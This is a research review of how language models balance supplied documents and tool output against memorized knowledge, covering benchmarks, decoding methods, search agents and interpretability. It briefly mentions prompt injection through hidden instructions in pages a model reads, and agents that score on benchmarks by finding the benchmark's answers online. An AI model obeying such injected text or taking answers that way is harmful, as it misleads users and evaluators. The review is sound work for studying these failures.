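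These results seem to conflict with the perfect compliance that Jeripity Venkata found under a similar instruction, but the difference may come from the tasks. Jeripity Venkata's models only had to repeat a name from a single sentence. Sun and colleagues used longer passages and required an explanation followed by a choice among four options, which gives models more opportunities to draw on remembered facts. Nobody has compared the two formats directly, so this explanation is a guess.

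The models did worst on the tasks that called for both the document's answer and their own. When the passage plausibly contradicted memory, the five open models selected exactly the two right options at most 2.1% of the time, and three of them never did. They gave only one of the two answers, or a wrong one. This task is the closest to what a reader of a blended answer would want, since it asks for both versions side by side.

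### Judges that use their own knowledge

Researchers often have one model grade another's reply by comparing it with a reference answer. The judge is supposed to rely only on the reference but can override it with what it has memorized. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades on 50 replies with human grades. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when two graders always agree. Kappa was 0.90 between two humans and averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and the humans.

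In one case, the question was whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was yes. The supplied passage also recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The tested model repeated the passage, as instructed, and GPT-4o marked the reply incorrect because the advice was dangerous. The objection was sensible, but the grade was an error because GPT-4o's task was to compare the reply with the reference answer.

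Fifty items is a small sample, and GPT-4o was the only judge tested. Sun and colleagues suspect that the problem may be worse in GPT-5.2 because its memory-only score fell so far. That inference is shaky, because GPT-5.2's score fell from relying too much on passages, while a judge that rejects a reference relies too much on its memory.

### Passages that displace known answers

An extra passage can make a model's answers worse even when it contradicts nothing. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) first confirmed that a model could state a fact, then asked questions that required that fact while supplying a supportive, complementary, conflicting or irrelevant passage. The irrelevant passages were random ones about the same sort of property, such as another person's occupation. They tested six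 models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1, on biology, general facts and common sense.

They report that models failed to use their memorized knowledge whether the supplied passage complemented it, conflicted with it or was irrelevant. On the biology questions, every model did this in more than 60% of cases. Complementary passages show the problem most clearly because the model needs both sources to answer. A simplified example asks for the shape of the planet where Z-man was born, and the passage says only that he was born on Earth. Given the passage alone, Llama 3.1 70B chose "unknown" for 62.7% of the biology questions. When the researchers also wrote the remembered fact into the context, it did so for 0.08%. The model could state the fact and could use it when it appeared in the context, but usually failed to combine it with the passage on its own.

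Telling models more bluntly to use their own knowledge made some of them answer "unknown" less often. The 62.7% rate came from a prompt that told the model to combine the passage with its own knowledge. When the prompt instead warned that the passage was insufficient and told the model to use its own knowledge, the rate fell to 23.9%. GPT-4o's rate fell from 59.9% to 26.9%. The blunter prompt made little difference for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 2-7B, which still chose "unknown" more than two thirds of the time.

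Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, found a similar loss of accuracy in the newer GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 and in three open models. They selected questions that a model answered correctly and confidently without documents, then supplied a passage that restated the answer or a distractor that mentioned something similar, such as a nearby year. Accuracy was 100% by construction without documents and fell when they added the passages, most clearly with the distractors. In one example, a model that knew the United States normalized relations with China on January 1, 1979 changed its answer to 1978 after reading about a major announcement that year.

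Tao and Agrawal call it neutral regression when a model loses a known answer after being given a passage that adds nothing. The name doesn't fit all of their distractors, because one is wrong rather than neutral. It states that it took until 1780 to ratify the Articles of Confederation and put the government into operation, but the Articles took effect on March 1, 1781. The prompt also tells the model to answer "using only the references above", so a model has to override the document to answer 1781. Switching to 1780 is therefore a failure if graded against the facts, but not if graded against the instruction.

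### Tool results and changed programming interfaces

A tool result, such as a calculator's output, enters the context like any other text, but the model chooses what to request, so a bad request can cause a bad result. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) had seven models answer each question twice, once from memory alone and once with tools alone, and counted a conflict whenever the two answers differed. The questions came from standard tests of school knowledge, mathematics and graduate-level science.

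The two answers differed on 14.1% of the questions for GPT-4o, 15.5% for Llama 3.3 70B, and 83.2% for Groq's tool-using Llama 3 8B. The write-up reports an average of 49.8%, but the seven rates in its results average 39.9%.

For the small models, the tool was usually the worse source. When the Groq model's answers differed, only the memory answer was right on 38.1% of all questions and only the tool answer on 1.2%. A model like that should keep to its memory, and it did: it almost never gave up a correct remembered answer for a wrong tool result. The large models had more to gain from choosing well. When the tool was right and memory wrong, GPT-4o still ended up with a wrong answer 41.9% of the time, and in the reverse case 41.7%. That is not much better than tossing a coin between the two. (The discussion in the paper treats these percentages as shares of all answers, which doesn't match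 how the researchers define them.)

Programming is a clear everyday example of when a model should follow the context, because libraries change after training ends. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights solve Python problems and noted the functions and operators each solution used. They then told the models in the prompt that Python had removed one of those functions or operators, and asked them to solve the problem again.

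The models mostly kept using the removed function or operator. The 8-billion-weight model called the removed function in 82.6% of its programs and used the removed operator in 89.4%. The smallest model did so about 95% of the time in both cases. When a third version of the prompt named an identical replacement, the largest model used only the replacement in 25.7% of programs, only the old function in 52.2%, and both in 13.8%. Bae and colleagues conclude that mentioning a replacement may make things worse, because a smaller share of the programs that complied also worked. But the share of all programs that both complied and worked stayed at 14.1% for the 8-billion-weight model and fell from 11.1% to 4.1% for the 3-billion-weight model.

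All of these removals were invented, and some, such as the removal of an operator, were implausible. A model that rejects a false claim about Python is arguably correcting the document. Some prompts instead described an imaginary language that was like Python except for the change, so using the old function was clearly an error. The published figures combine both kinds of prompt, so they don't separate rejecting a false claim from overlooking the supplied text. The models were also small, and the results don't show how current coding assistants behave.

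### Context-aware decoding

Changing how the software picks each token can make a model rely more on its document. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) proposed one such method, context-aware decoding. In its motivating example, a LLaMA model was given a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answered that Argentina had won two.

At each step the software runs the model twice, once with the document in the context and once without. Each run produces a logit for every token, which is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The software then combines the two:

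adjusted logit = (1 + a) × logit with the document − a × logit without it

The number a sets the strength, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding. In terms of probabilities, the method multiplies each token's probability with the document by

(probability with the document ÷ probability without it)ᵃ

and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. A token gains if the document made it more likely and loses if the model favored it anyway.

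The invented figures below apply this to the Boeing 717, where the passage gives 90 seats and the model has memorized 117. For simplicity, all other answers are grouped as one token.

| Answer | Without the document | With the document | Adjusted, a = 0.5 | Adjusted, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (document) | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| 117 (memory) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Anything else | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.003 |

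With a = 1, the document's answer gets a weight of 0.45² ÷ 0.02, or about 10.1. The remembered answer gets 0.50² ÷ 0.90, about 0.28, and everything else gets 0.05² ÷ 0.08, about 0.03. Dividing 10.1 by the total gives the document's answer a probability of 0.97.

The example also shows that a final answer is a crude guide to whether a model ignored its document. Software that picks the most probable token outputs 117 with or without the passage, even though the passage raised the probability of 90 from 0.02 to 0.45. Context-aware decoding amplifies the difference between the two runs, so it would have no effect if the document had left the probabilities unchanged.

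Shi and colleagues tested context-aware decoding on NQ-Swap, a set of Natural Questions passages in which Longpre and colleagues had replaced the answer with another name. LLaMA with 30 billion weights gave the name in the passage 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with a = 1. On MemoTrap, which asks for a well-known proverb with an unusual ending, such as "Better late than" followed by "early", the same model's accuracy rose from 25.8% to 50.6%. With Meta's OPT models, the gain on both sets grew with model size.

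These improvements are large but start from a low base, and the model still missed the document's answer on most NQ-Swap questions. The benchmark is also built on the assumption that the model should follow the document. Every altered passage in NQ-Swap is false, so a higher score means more false answers, which counts as an improvement only because the task is to report what the passage contains.

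### When the document is wrong

The formula does not account for whether the supplied passage is correct. If the passage's figure of 717 is wrong, the formula still gives it a probability of 0.97, whereas ordinary decoding would have narrowly favored the right figure.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, show that this is a property of the whole family of methods. They write the adjusted probability of a token as proportional to

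(probability without the document)^(1−τ) × (probability with the document)^τ

At τ = 0 the document has no effect, and at τ = 1 the result is ordinary decoding with the document. Values in between give a compromise between the two. Context-aware decoding uses τ = 1 + a, which goes beyond the distribution the model produces when given the document. If a model favors the right answer by itself but a wrong document changes its answer, the switch happens at some τ between 0 and 1, and raising τ further widens the wrong answer's lead, so no fixed setting above 1 is safe if documents are sometimes wrong.

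To measure the harm, they asked each model about each fact in three wordings, without documents, and counted the fact as known if all three answers were right. They then supplied an incorrect passage about the known facts. The existing methods kept the right answer less than 6% of the time. Their own method, which at each token chooses between going beyond the document and compromising with memory, kept it 16% to 33% of the time across four model families, without losing accuracy when the document was right.

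Context-aware decoding can also make answers worse when the document and the model's memory agree. *CoCoA* (2025) attributes this to the method's fixed strength, which over-corrects in such cases. An example from Tao and Agrawal asks who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model's memory and the passage both gave the correct answer, Michael Gambon, and so did ordinary decoding. Context-aware decoding changed the answer to Richard Harris, the actor who had died.

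An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the passage lowers Gambon's probability from 0.95 to 0.88, because it spreads some probability to other names, and raises Harris's from 0.01 to 0.10. With a = 1, Gambon's weight is 0.88² ÷ 0.95, about 0.82, and Harris's is 0.10² ÷ 0.01, or 1. Harris wins with a probability of only 0.10 because the passage raised that probability tenfold.

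Later methods vary the strength of the adjustment. AdaCAD, which Wang and colleagues published in 2025, sets *a* to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which measures how much they differ and is zero when they match. The adjustment is therefore small when the document has little effect on the model's predictions. In the Dumbledore example, though, AdaCAD also answered "Richard Harris".

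Tao and Agrawal instead use the divergence to choose between the sources. If the two distributions are close and the model is confident without the document, their software takes the token the model would choose without it. Otherwise it takes the token chosen with the document, provided that token is clearly the most likely, and uses a contrastive method only for the remaining 1% to 2% of tokens. Jiang and colleagues compare the model's top probability with and without the document. If it is higher with the document, their method extrapolates beyond the with-document distribution. Otherwise it interpolates between the two distributions.

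The published formulas and thresholds are specific enough to run on the 717 example.

| Method | Signal | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding with the document | None | 117 |
| Context-aware decoding, a = 1 | None | 90 |
| AdaCAD | Divergence of 0.15, so a = 0.15 | 90 |
| Tao and Agrawal | Divergence below 0.3, confident without the document | 117 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Top probability falls from 0.90 to 0.50 | 117 |

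The two newer methods preserve the remembered answer here, which is right if the passage is wrong but overrides the source if the user asked for the passage's figure. All of these signals come from the model's own probabilities, which are the same in both cases, so the methods can't distinguish confident answers that are correct from those that are out of date.

The gains over ordinary decoding can also be modest. On 100 unfiltered questions with misleading passages, Llama 3.1 8B scored 50% without the passages. With them, it scored 29% under ordinary decoding and 31% under Tao and Agrawal's method. That method's advantage over context-aware decoding was much larger, but mainly because the older method does poorly on such passages. All of these methods need two runs of the model and access to its token probabilities. Tao and Agrawal could not apply theirs to GPT-5-mini or GPT-5.2 because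 the public interface does not expose those probabilities.

### Prompts, training and forced quotation

Most people who want a model to stick to a document tell it to. That works well in some tests, including Jeripity Venkata's, but stronger wording doesn't reliably help. Sun and colleagues compared "Try to answer based on", a neutral version, and "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". Mistral-7B's average score across the tasks rose from 45.7 with the weakest wording to 49.5 with the strongest, while OLMo2-7B's fell from 45.2 to 30.8.

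Sun and colleagues argue that their main pattern holds whatever the wording. In their follow-up experiment, it holds for Mistral's memory-only tasks but reverses on its document-only tasks. With neutral wording, Mistral scored 57.5 on the document-only tasks with plausible contradictions and 44.8 with supporting passages, compared with 28.5 and 65.3 in the main experiment. They don't explain the reversal, so Mistral's document-only scores deserve less trust than the others.

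Prompts did little to reduce tool conflicts either. When Cheng, Pan and Amiri warned models to watch for misinformation, the rate at which tool and memory answers differed fell by 0.3 to 4.3 points. Rephrasing the information as somebody's opinion raised the rate slightly for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Retrieving extra documents lowered it most, by 1.9 to 19.7 points, although fewer disagreements do not necessarily mean more correct answers.

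Training can make a model more likely to follow the supplied text. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, two FLAN-T5 models, which Google had trained further to follow instructions, gave the passage's answer on 71.4% and 73.0% of NQ-Swap questions with ordinary decoding. No model without such training exceeded 19.1%. Context-aware decoding added only 1.9 and 4.1 points to the FLAN-T5 models' scores, and it lowered their scores on the original questions by 1.5 and 3.0 points. These results compare different models and don't come from a controlled experiment. FLAN-T5's extra training had also included Natural Questions, so the models had already practiced this task.

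*Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) argues that training of this kind is expensive and specific to one task, and that prompting methods depend heavily on how the prompt is designed. The paper makes these criticisms to motivate another decoding method, but the results above are consistent with them.

Requiring a model to quote may be the most dependable method when the document states the answer. In the extraction task, where the model had to copy whole sentences, contradictions made little difference. Qwen2.5-14B scored 78.4 with supporting passages, 79.5 with plausible contradictions and 81.2 with implausible ones. On document-only questions about the same passages, its accuracy fell sharply, from 87.4 to 70.2 and 41.6. The scales differ because the extraction score gives partial credit for overlapping text. Quotation can't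 answer a question that requires combining two sentences or drawing an inference, and a model that goes on to explain its quotation can start relying on memory again.

### What reliance on the document costs

Anything that makes a model rely more on its document also does so when the document is wrong. Sun and colleagues show this by adding an explanation to each plausible contradiction to support its false answer. The table gives each open model's accuracy under a plausible contradiction.

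| Model | Document only, plain | Document only, with explanation | Memory only, plain | Memory only, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.5 | 42.2 | 18.4 | 6.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 11.9 | 7.4 |
| OLMo2-13B | 16.0 | 20.2 | 31.6 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2 | 57.4 | 48.5 | 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.2 | 85.5 | 25.7 | 4.1 |

The explanation helped four of the five models on document-only tasks and hurt all five on memory-only tasks. Qwen2.5-14B gained 15.3 points on the first and lost 21.6 on the second, leaving it almost unable to answer from its own knowledge when given a persuasive passage.

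Repeating the plain passage until it was as long as the explained one took less work and apparently gave better results overall. It raised document-only scores by about as much or more, and it interfered less with memory-only tasks. The remaining errors tended to match whichever answer appeared more often in the context, which would be a problem for a retrieval system that fetches several copies of the same mistaken article.

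Sun and colleagues point out that a model that follows its context blindly is also more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read.

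## Answers that agree with the document and add to it

A model's answer can show whether it used its memory or the supplied passage when the two conflict, but not when they agree. If both give 117 as the number of seats on a Boeing 717, the answer is 117 whichever source the model used. A closed-book test can establish that the model can state the figure without the passage, but not whether it relied on memory once it had the passage.

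Longer answers also contain statements that appear nowhere in the documents, and the model may have remembered, inferred or invented them. Some researchers train classifiers to identify a statement's source from the model's internal activations. Most instead measure whether the supplied text supports each statement, which is easier, but readers tend to treat the result as a measure of where the statement came from.

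### Two hundred Wikipedia topics

The best-known figure of this kind comes from the 2024 study behind the Boeing 717 example. Tao and colleagues wanted the models' memorized knowledge to agree with the supplied text, so they chose subjects that had most likely appeared in the training data. They took 200 Wikipedia articles of more than 1,000 words and had GPT-4o split them into sentences that each state one fact. For example, a sentence giving Mariah Carey's birth date and birthplace became two. They kept 50 sentences per article and checked 1,000 of the 10,000 by hand. Twelve of those 1,000 still stated more than one fact or had changed meaning.

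For each topic, the researchers supplied 2 sentences, then 4, and so on up to 50, and asked each model to tell them about the topic using this information. They also made the request without supplying any sentences. The nine models were GPT-4o, three Claude 3 models, two Llama 3 models, two Mistral models and Microsoft's small Phi-3.

GPT-4o then also broke each answer into one-fact sentences, and a program called INFUSE scored each one from 0 to 1 for whether the supplied sentences imply it. The researchers chose 0.5 as the cutoff between contextual and parametric sentences after three annotators read a sample of the unclear cases. Only about 10% of sentences scored in the middle range, and excluding scores between 0.3 and 0.7 did not change the overall pattern.

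With 10 supplied sentences, the context supported 56% of an average answer. The share rose to 64% with 20 sentences and 67% with 30, then stayed there with 40 and 50. So from 30 sentences on, about a third of an average answer had no support in the context. With 50 sentences, Phi-3 reached only 49%, while the other eight models ranged from 66% to 72%. None of the models used all of the context, and when it was longer they drew mostly on the earlier sentences.

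### Reading "70% context, 30% memory"

Tao and colleagues summarize this as a reliance on roughly 70% contextual and 30% parametric knowledge. But the procedure labels only whether the context supports each sentence, not where the model got the information.

The models could have produced many of the supported sentences from memory, because Tao and colleagues had picked topics that the models knew. For five topics, they compared the answer written without any supplied sentences with the full set of 50 supplied sentences, and found the two highly consistent. They present this as proof that the sources did not conflict, but it also means that a "contextual" sentence may have come from memory.

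The unsupported third can include remembered claims, inferences, inventions and sentences that INFUSE scored wrongly. The researchers' check against Wikipedia doesn't distinguish them, because both inferences and remembered claims can be true or false.

In a side experiment, Tao and colleagues asked models about the pro-Palestinian university protests of April 2024, which the models had probably not seen in training. Without any supplied text, most models replied that they lacked information, but Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral 8x22B answered confidently. The researchers suspect that these three drew on similar earlier events. Every sentence of such an answer would count as parametric knowledge, including any invented details about an event that the weights may not contain.

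And since the unsupported share nearly vanished under the stricter prompt, 30% describes only how these models responded to one fairly open request.

### Sentences that match documents the model never saw

A cleaner test is to have a model write an answer without documents and then check it against them. *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) did this with questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each document set had three or four snippets of about 100 words. For 100 questions, three annotators labelled each answer sentence as supported, partly supported or not supported, and the majority label counted. Their agreement was reasonably high (0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect).

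The models were GPT-3.5, Alpaca (an open model with 7 billion weights), and WebGPT, which OpenAI had trained to search the web and write answers from what it found. The annotators compared the answers written without documents to the documents WebGPT had retrieved.

| Model | Documents in the context | Supported | Partly supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Retrieved by WebGPT | 95% | 2% | 3% |
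| GPT-3.5 | Retrieved by WebGPT | 85% | 4% | 11% |
| GPT-3.5 | Collected by people | 73% | 7% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 22% | 8% | 70% |
| Alpaca | Retrieved by WebGPT | 61% | 7% | 32% |
| Alpaca | None | 23% | 6% | 71% |

When models answered without documents, more than a fifth of their sentences were fully supported by documents they had never received. Tao's rule would mislabel those sentences as contextual. Some are probably generic statements that any decent answer would include, but the models still produced them from their weights.

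The documents still clearly mattered. Without documents, GPT-3.5 wrote about nine sentences per answer, and about two had support. With WebGPT's documents, it wrote six or seven, and between five and six had support. The documents therefore probably contributed to most of the supported sentences. Subtracting 22% from 85% would not give the exact share, because the documents also changed which sentences the model wrote, and no label shows which of them it would have written anyway.

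15% of the sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote from WebGPT's documents lacked full support. Chen and colleagues read up to 30 unsupported sentences from each setting with documents and sorted them into overlapping types. In 72% of these sentences, some of the content wasn't in the documents, and in 54% of cases the documents didn't contain an answer to the question. About 14% were annotation errors.

In one sentence categorized as "hallucinated facts", the model wrote that people can buy shares from a broker or through an online trading platform. That is true and widely known, so the model most likely remembered it. Another sentence combined documents incorrectly, an error that made up 14% of the cases. According to the documents, explosions produce relatively larger P waves (the fastest seismic waves) than earthquakes do, but the model wrote the reverse. Chen and colleagues note that the model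 had copied most of the sentence from the documents, so attributing it to memory because the documents do not support it would be almost entirely wrong.

The table also gives reason to distrust any general ratio. Among three models given the same documents, the share of supported sentences ranged from 61% to 95%, and WebGPT, the only one trained to write from retrieved text, had the highest. The last sentence of an answer was also almost twice as likely to lack support as the others.

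### Unsupported content in newer systems

Research from 2025 and 2026 covers much stronger models, but the rates are hard to compare because each counts something different.

Some tests supply a document and require the model to stay within it. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) has 1,719 prompts, with documents of up to 32,000 tokens and instructions such as to answer only from the context. An updated version in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) keeps the prompts but uses different grading models. Both versions measure whether an answer is consistent with the document and the request. The prompt writers avoided tasks that need expert knowledge or mathematical reasoning, which are presumably the tasks where a model would most need to add something that isn't in the document.

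Other tests use facts that no model can have memorized. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) uses a corpus about a simulated world and asks 150 questions about facts that the corpus doesn't contain, so the right response is to say that the information is missing. GLM-4.5 invented an answer for 2.1% of these questions and Llama 3.1 70B for 38.8%. These figures show how often the models invent answers when the information is missing, and they almost entirely exclude remembered facts.

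Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) object to tests that restrict a model to the supplied text, because such tests also measure how well it follows instructions. Their benchmark, *HalluHard*, lets models use what they know but requires a citation for each factual claim. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and another model writes two follow-up questions for each. A grading program looks up the cited source and counts a claim as hallucinated if the source does not exist or does not support it. For programming, it counts a whole response as hallucinated if it uses packages or functions that do not exist.

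By this count, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 30.2% with web search and 60.0% without. GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode had rates of 38.2% and 53.8%. On research questions with search, few of the failures came from invented or misidentified sources. Claude cited such sources for 7.0% of claims, while for 29.5% the cited source didn't support the content. For GPT-5.2, these rates were 6.4% and 51.6%. A true statement with the wrong citation counts as a failure, so the rates overstate how much of the content was false.

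The runs without search are a modern counterpart to Chen's answers without documents. On legal questions, 33.5% of GPT-5.2's claims failed without search, so about two thirds had a real source that supported them although the model had looked nothing up. With search, 35.6% failed. Fan and colleagues treat a citation that checks out as evidence that the model is drawing on the cited document. This evidence is fairly weak, because a model can learn what a court decided from a textbook or a news article and still cite the ruling.

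Audits of commercial search products compare answers with the sources each product lists. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that the listed sources did not support 74.6% of statements from YouChat's deep-research mode and 97.5% from Perplexity's. Citation accuracy was between 40% and 80%. The audit included debate-style questions, and the 97.5% figure is hard to interpret as the share of an answer that a system made up or remembered.

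*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) helps explain how such high rates can arise. The citation immediately after a claim supported it only 30–46% of the time. Citations elsewhere in the answer supported a substantial share of the remaining claims, and some claims matched search results that the agent had retrieved but never cited. Checking only the adjacent citation would therefore make far more claims look unsupported than checking every page the agent retrieved. For claims with no match anywhere, the paper suggests that the model "potentially generated" them from parametric knowledge, but this group would also include inferences and inventions.

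The measured rate of unsupported content also depends on the grader. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) examined 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, a tool that answers questions from Reddit posts. MiniCheck, a specialized checking program, found no support for 28.8% of the claims, and a language model used as a judge found none for 11.0%. Both flagged only 8.7%. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a Qwen model labelled 65.2% of 916 repaired answers hallucinatory, while Google's Gemma labelled 97.7% of the same answers hallucinatory. The graders agreed more on comparisons. All three graders in the repair experiment found fewer hallucinatory answers after the repairs, and both checkers of Reddit Answers found the most unsupported claims in finance.

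Chen and colleagues had already run into this with an automatic checker built on T5. When GPT-3.5 answered from WebGPT's documents, the checker found support for 73.5% of its sentences and human annotators found support for 85%. When GPT-3.5 answered without documents, the figures were 34.0% and 22%. Part of these differences may come from the questions, because the annotators labelled answers to 100 and the checker scored answers to all 271. The checker also found support for 76.3% of the sentences in answers that people had written from documents they had collected themselves. Careful human writers would therefore also get a rate of around 25% unsupported content from this checker.

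### Correct answers after a search

Search agents are models that decide what to look up, read the results and search again if needed. Because they answer only after searching, a correct answer looks like something they found.

Cai, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Think Big, Search Small*, tested this assumption while choosing a model to write the final answers in their system. They gave two candidates 3,869 questions from five benchmarks commonly used for search agents, without retrieval. A DeepSeek model got 36.65% exactly right and Qwen3-32B got 18.58%. They chose Qwen because with DeepSeek they couldn't have told whether correct answers came from good searching or prior knowledge.

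DeepSeek's 36.65% excludes 256 questions that the agent planning the searches answered without issuing a query, so it covers only questions that the agent looked up. An agent's decision to search is weak evidence that the model didn't know the answer.

Working as a search agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 37.24% on the same questions, 0.6 points higher than the score without retrieval. The comparison is loose because the write-up identifies the model in the no-retrieval test only as "DeepSeek", and the two runs could have answered different questions correctly despite their similar totals. Exact match also rejects correct answers that are worded differently. A more lenient model judge accepted 57.89% of the agent's answers, but there is no such score for the run without retrieval.

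Cai and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's high score to overlap between its training data and the benchmarks. But many of the questions concern subjects on Wikipedia, so the model could also know the facts without having seen the questions. Cai and colleagues go too far in treating Qwen's lower score as confirmation that its correct answers depend on the retrieved evidence. Qwen3-32B scored 36.86% when it planned and ran the searches and wrote the answers, so it may have already known up to half of the answers it got right.

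*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines how agents use memorized knowledge, starting with BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI designed to require persistent web browsing. Without any tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. The researchers then gave six models a search tool but removed every document that supported the correct answer, leaving irrelevant pages and misleading ones on similar subjects. The models averaged 26.1% without tools and 6.2% with this search tool, and MiniMax fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

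*LiveBrowseComp* argues that agents mostly guess from memory, search to confirm the guess, and get lost when they find no confirmation. As evidence, it traces where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved page. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

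The drop could have other causes. The remaining pages included deliberately misleading ones, and Tao and Agrawal's results show that distractors can displace a correct answer the model has memorized. An agent that doesn't answer without evidence would also lose points here, although a user might prefer such an agent. The tracing has the same weakness as the 70/30 ratio, because an idea that first appears in the model's reasoning may be an inference from the pages it has read.

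To keep models from answering from memory, the researchers wrote 335 questions that each depend on an obscure fact published in the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2% on them. With search, GPT-5.4 scored 43.2%, compared with 72.1% on BrowseComp, and MiniMax M2.5 scored 28.0%, compared with 60.4%. People solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions are probably not much harder to research. The abstract reports that the models' scores dropped by 25 to 40 points from BrowseComp, but the published scores show drops of 13.8 to 35.8 points. DeepSeek v3.2 had the smallest drop and moved from last among the eleven models to sixth.

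Agents can also get a benchmark question right by finding the benchmark itself online. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes search results that reveal a benchmark's name or question identifiers, pages that include the article the question was based on, and pages that contain the answer. An agent that copies its answer from such a page has taken it from the context without doing the research the question was supposed to require.

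## How the two sources combine inside the network

A finished answer often doesn't show which parts came from memory and which from the supplied text, so some researchers study the calculations that produced it. They record the numbers inside the network, switch off parts of it, and see how the probabilities of the possible answers change. This requires access to the weights, so the findings come from open models, most of them small.

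### The running state

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of similar layers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in its input. At first the list represents little more than the token itself, and each layer then adds to it. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, write the step for token i at layer ℓ as

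x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here x is the running state (often called the residual stream), a is what the layer's attention heads add, and m is what its feed-forward block adds. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's state into logits for the next token.

Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and the weights add up to 1. It then takes a weighted average of those tokens' states, transforms it with its own trained matrices, and adds the result to the current token's state. If the context contains "London" and a head puts most of its weight there, it can copy "London" to the position where the model is about to write its answer. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, has 1,200 attention heads in 48 layers.

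Feed-forward blocks process each token's state separately. Researchers usually describe them as a store of associations. When a state contains certain patterns, such as those for "Poland", a block adds related information, which could make "Warsaw" a more likely output.

Attention roughly corresponds to context and feed-forward blocks to parametric memory, but attention weights can also hold some of that memory. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) examined two attention heads that carry a country's name to the final position when a model has to name the capital. One of them also makes that country's capital a more likely answer, so its weights contain part of the association. The other can't do this and mostly amplifies whichever answer is already ahead.

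### One question, layer by layer

In one prompt, Yu and colleagues told a language model that the capital of Poland is London and then asked it for the capital. Jin and colleagues traced prompts of this form through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using only countries whose capitals the model had memorized. They set a block's additions to zero for one part of the prompt, over about five neighboring layers at a time, and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer changed.

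Removing the early feed-forward blocks changed the prediction considerably, while removing the late ones had little or no effect. Jin and colleagues infer that the early blocks add related information to the states of words such as "Poland". If so, Warsaw is already available in the early layers, but at the position of "Poland" rather than at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

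Information from the question reaches the last token next. The researchers blocked the last token's attention to one part of the prompt at a time. Blocking attention to the relation words ("capital of") in the early to middle layers hurt the prediction, as did blocking attention to "Poland" in the question in somewhat later layers.

In the middle and late layers, attention heads bring an answer to the last token. If the supplied text falsely names London as Poland's capital, they can copy "London" from the text or extract "Warsaw" from the model's internal state at the word "Poland". When GPT-2 XL answered from memory, blocking attention to the false capital made the remembered answer more likely, but blocking attention to the country's name in the same sentence made it less likely. A remembered fact can therefore reach the output through a word in the supplied text, so a head's attention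 to a document doesn't show that the answer came from the document.

Fouilhé and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to find where in the network one answer becomes more probable than the other. The technique applies the model's final output step to the running state after each layer, as though the network ended there. They ran 500 prompts per condition and compared the probabilities of the real and the planted capital at every layer. In every model family, the two probabilities separated decisively only in the second half of the network.

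Conflicts within parametric memory also appear in late layers. *Where Knowledge Collides* trained GPT-2 XL further on invented biographies, some of which gave the same person two different universities or employers, and compared it with a copy trained on one version of each biography. In both models, certainty about the next token rose until layer 40. After that, it kept rising in the model trained on consistent biographies and fell in the one trained on contradictory ones.

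The logit lens can miss information because it reads only what is already in a form the output step can use. Both capitals may be present much earlier in some other form.

### Memory heads and context heads

If late attention heads bring in the competing answers, changing those heads should change which answer wins. Yu and colleagues tested this in Pythia 1.4B. Because the final state is a sum, they could pass a single head's contribution through the output step and calculate how much it raised the logits of the remembered and the planted capital. They did this for all 384 heads on 200 prompts. The model had answered half of these from memory and half from the prompt.

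Head 7 in layer 15, one of 384 heads, seemed to control which answer the model gave. It consistently favored the remembered capital, and the researchers called it a memory head. When they multiplied its values by −0.7, which reverses its effect, the share of planted answers across the full set of prompts rose from 26% to 86.2% (the abstract gives 88%), and the share of remembered answers fell from 43% to 4%.

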